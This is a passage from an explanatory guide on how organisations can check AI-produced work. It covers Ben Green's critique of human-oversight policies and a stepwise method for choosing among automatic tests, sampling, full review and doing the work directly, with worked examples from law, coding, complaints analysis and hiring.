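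Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, made a more general objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot provide the oversight most of these policies call for. Such policies can legitimise a flawed tool, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person who approves the tool's output. Green argued that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

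Reviewers do catch errors, but Green's objection means that a reviewer's presence is poor evidence that a tool is safe. An employer could meet part of his demand by planting errors in a trial of a screening tool, such as suitable applicants placed among the rejections, and publishing how many its recruiters find. If they find few, the employer should change the process or not use the tool, even if a recruiter signs every decision.

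### Choosing how to check

An office can choose between automatic tests, sampling, full review and direct work by asking these questions in order:

1. Can a test that doesn't depend on the AI's own account show whether the result is right? If so, use automatic tests, and have a person check that they cover what matters.
2. Are there many similar items, and would a few remaining errors be acceptable? If so, check a random sample.
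3. Can a reviewer check the result against its sources in clearly less time than the work itself would take? If so, review it in full.
4. If the answer to all three is no, do the work directly.

If a missed error would be serious and hard to undo, passing a test or a sample check isn't enough, and the reviewer should go on to the third question.

*Human-AI Collaboration: From Paradoxes to Patterns* (Weiss, 2026) recommends delegating tasks that are well understood and self-contained, and reviewing at least a sample of the results. It assumes that the user is an expert who can judge the output, so the advice doesn't apply to beginners.

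| Task | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a court brief | Full review | A lookup can show that a case exists, but a lawyer has to read it to know whether it supports the point |
| Coding the shop's invoice program | Automatic tests | The owner can state the rules for refunds, and someone can turn them into tests before the agent starts |
| Analysing 200 complaints | Direct work | Sorting the rows and counting the blanks takes a few minutes, about as long as a thorough check |
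| Screening 200 job applications | Sampling the rejections, with full review of the shortlist | Reading every rejection would mean redoing the screening |

The choice can change with the size of the task. If the manager had 200,000 complaints, she couldn't look through them all herself, but she could have a program compare the number of rows in the spreadsheet with the number used to calculate each average. She could then read a sample of the rows left out of the averages.

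The amount of checking can also change with what the reviewer finds. If a recruiter reads 20 of the 170 rejected applications and one is from a suitable person, her best estimate is that the 170 include eight or nine suitable people. She should then correct the criteria and screen everyone again, or read the other 150.
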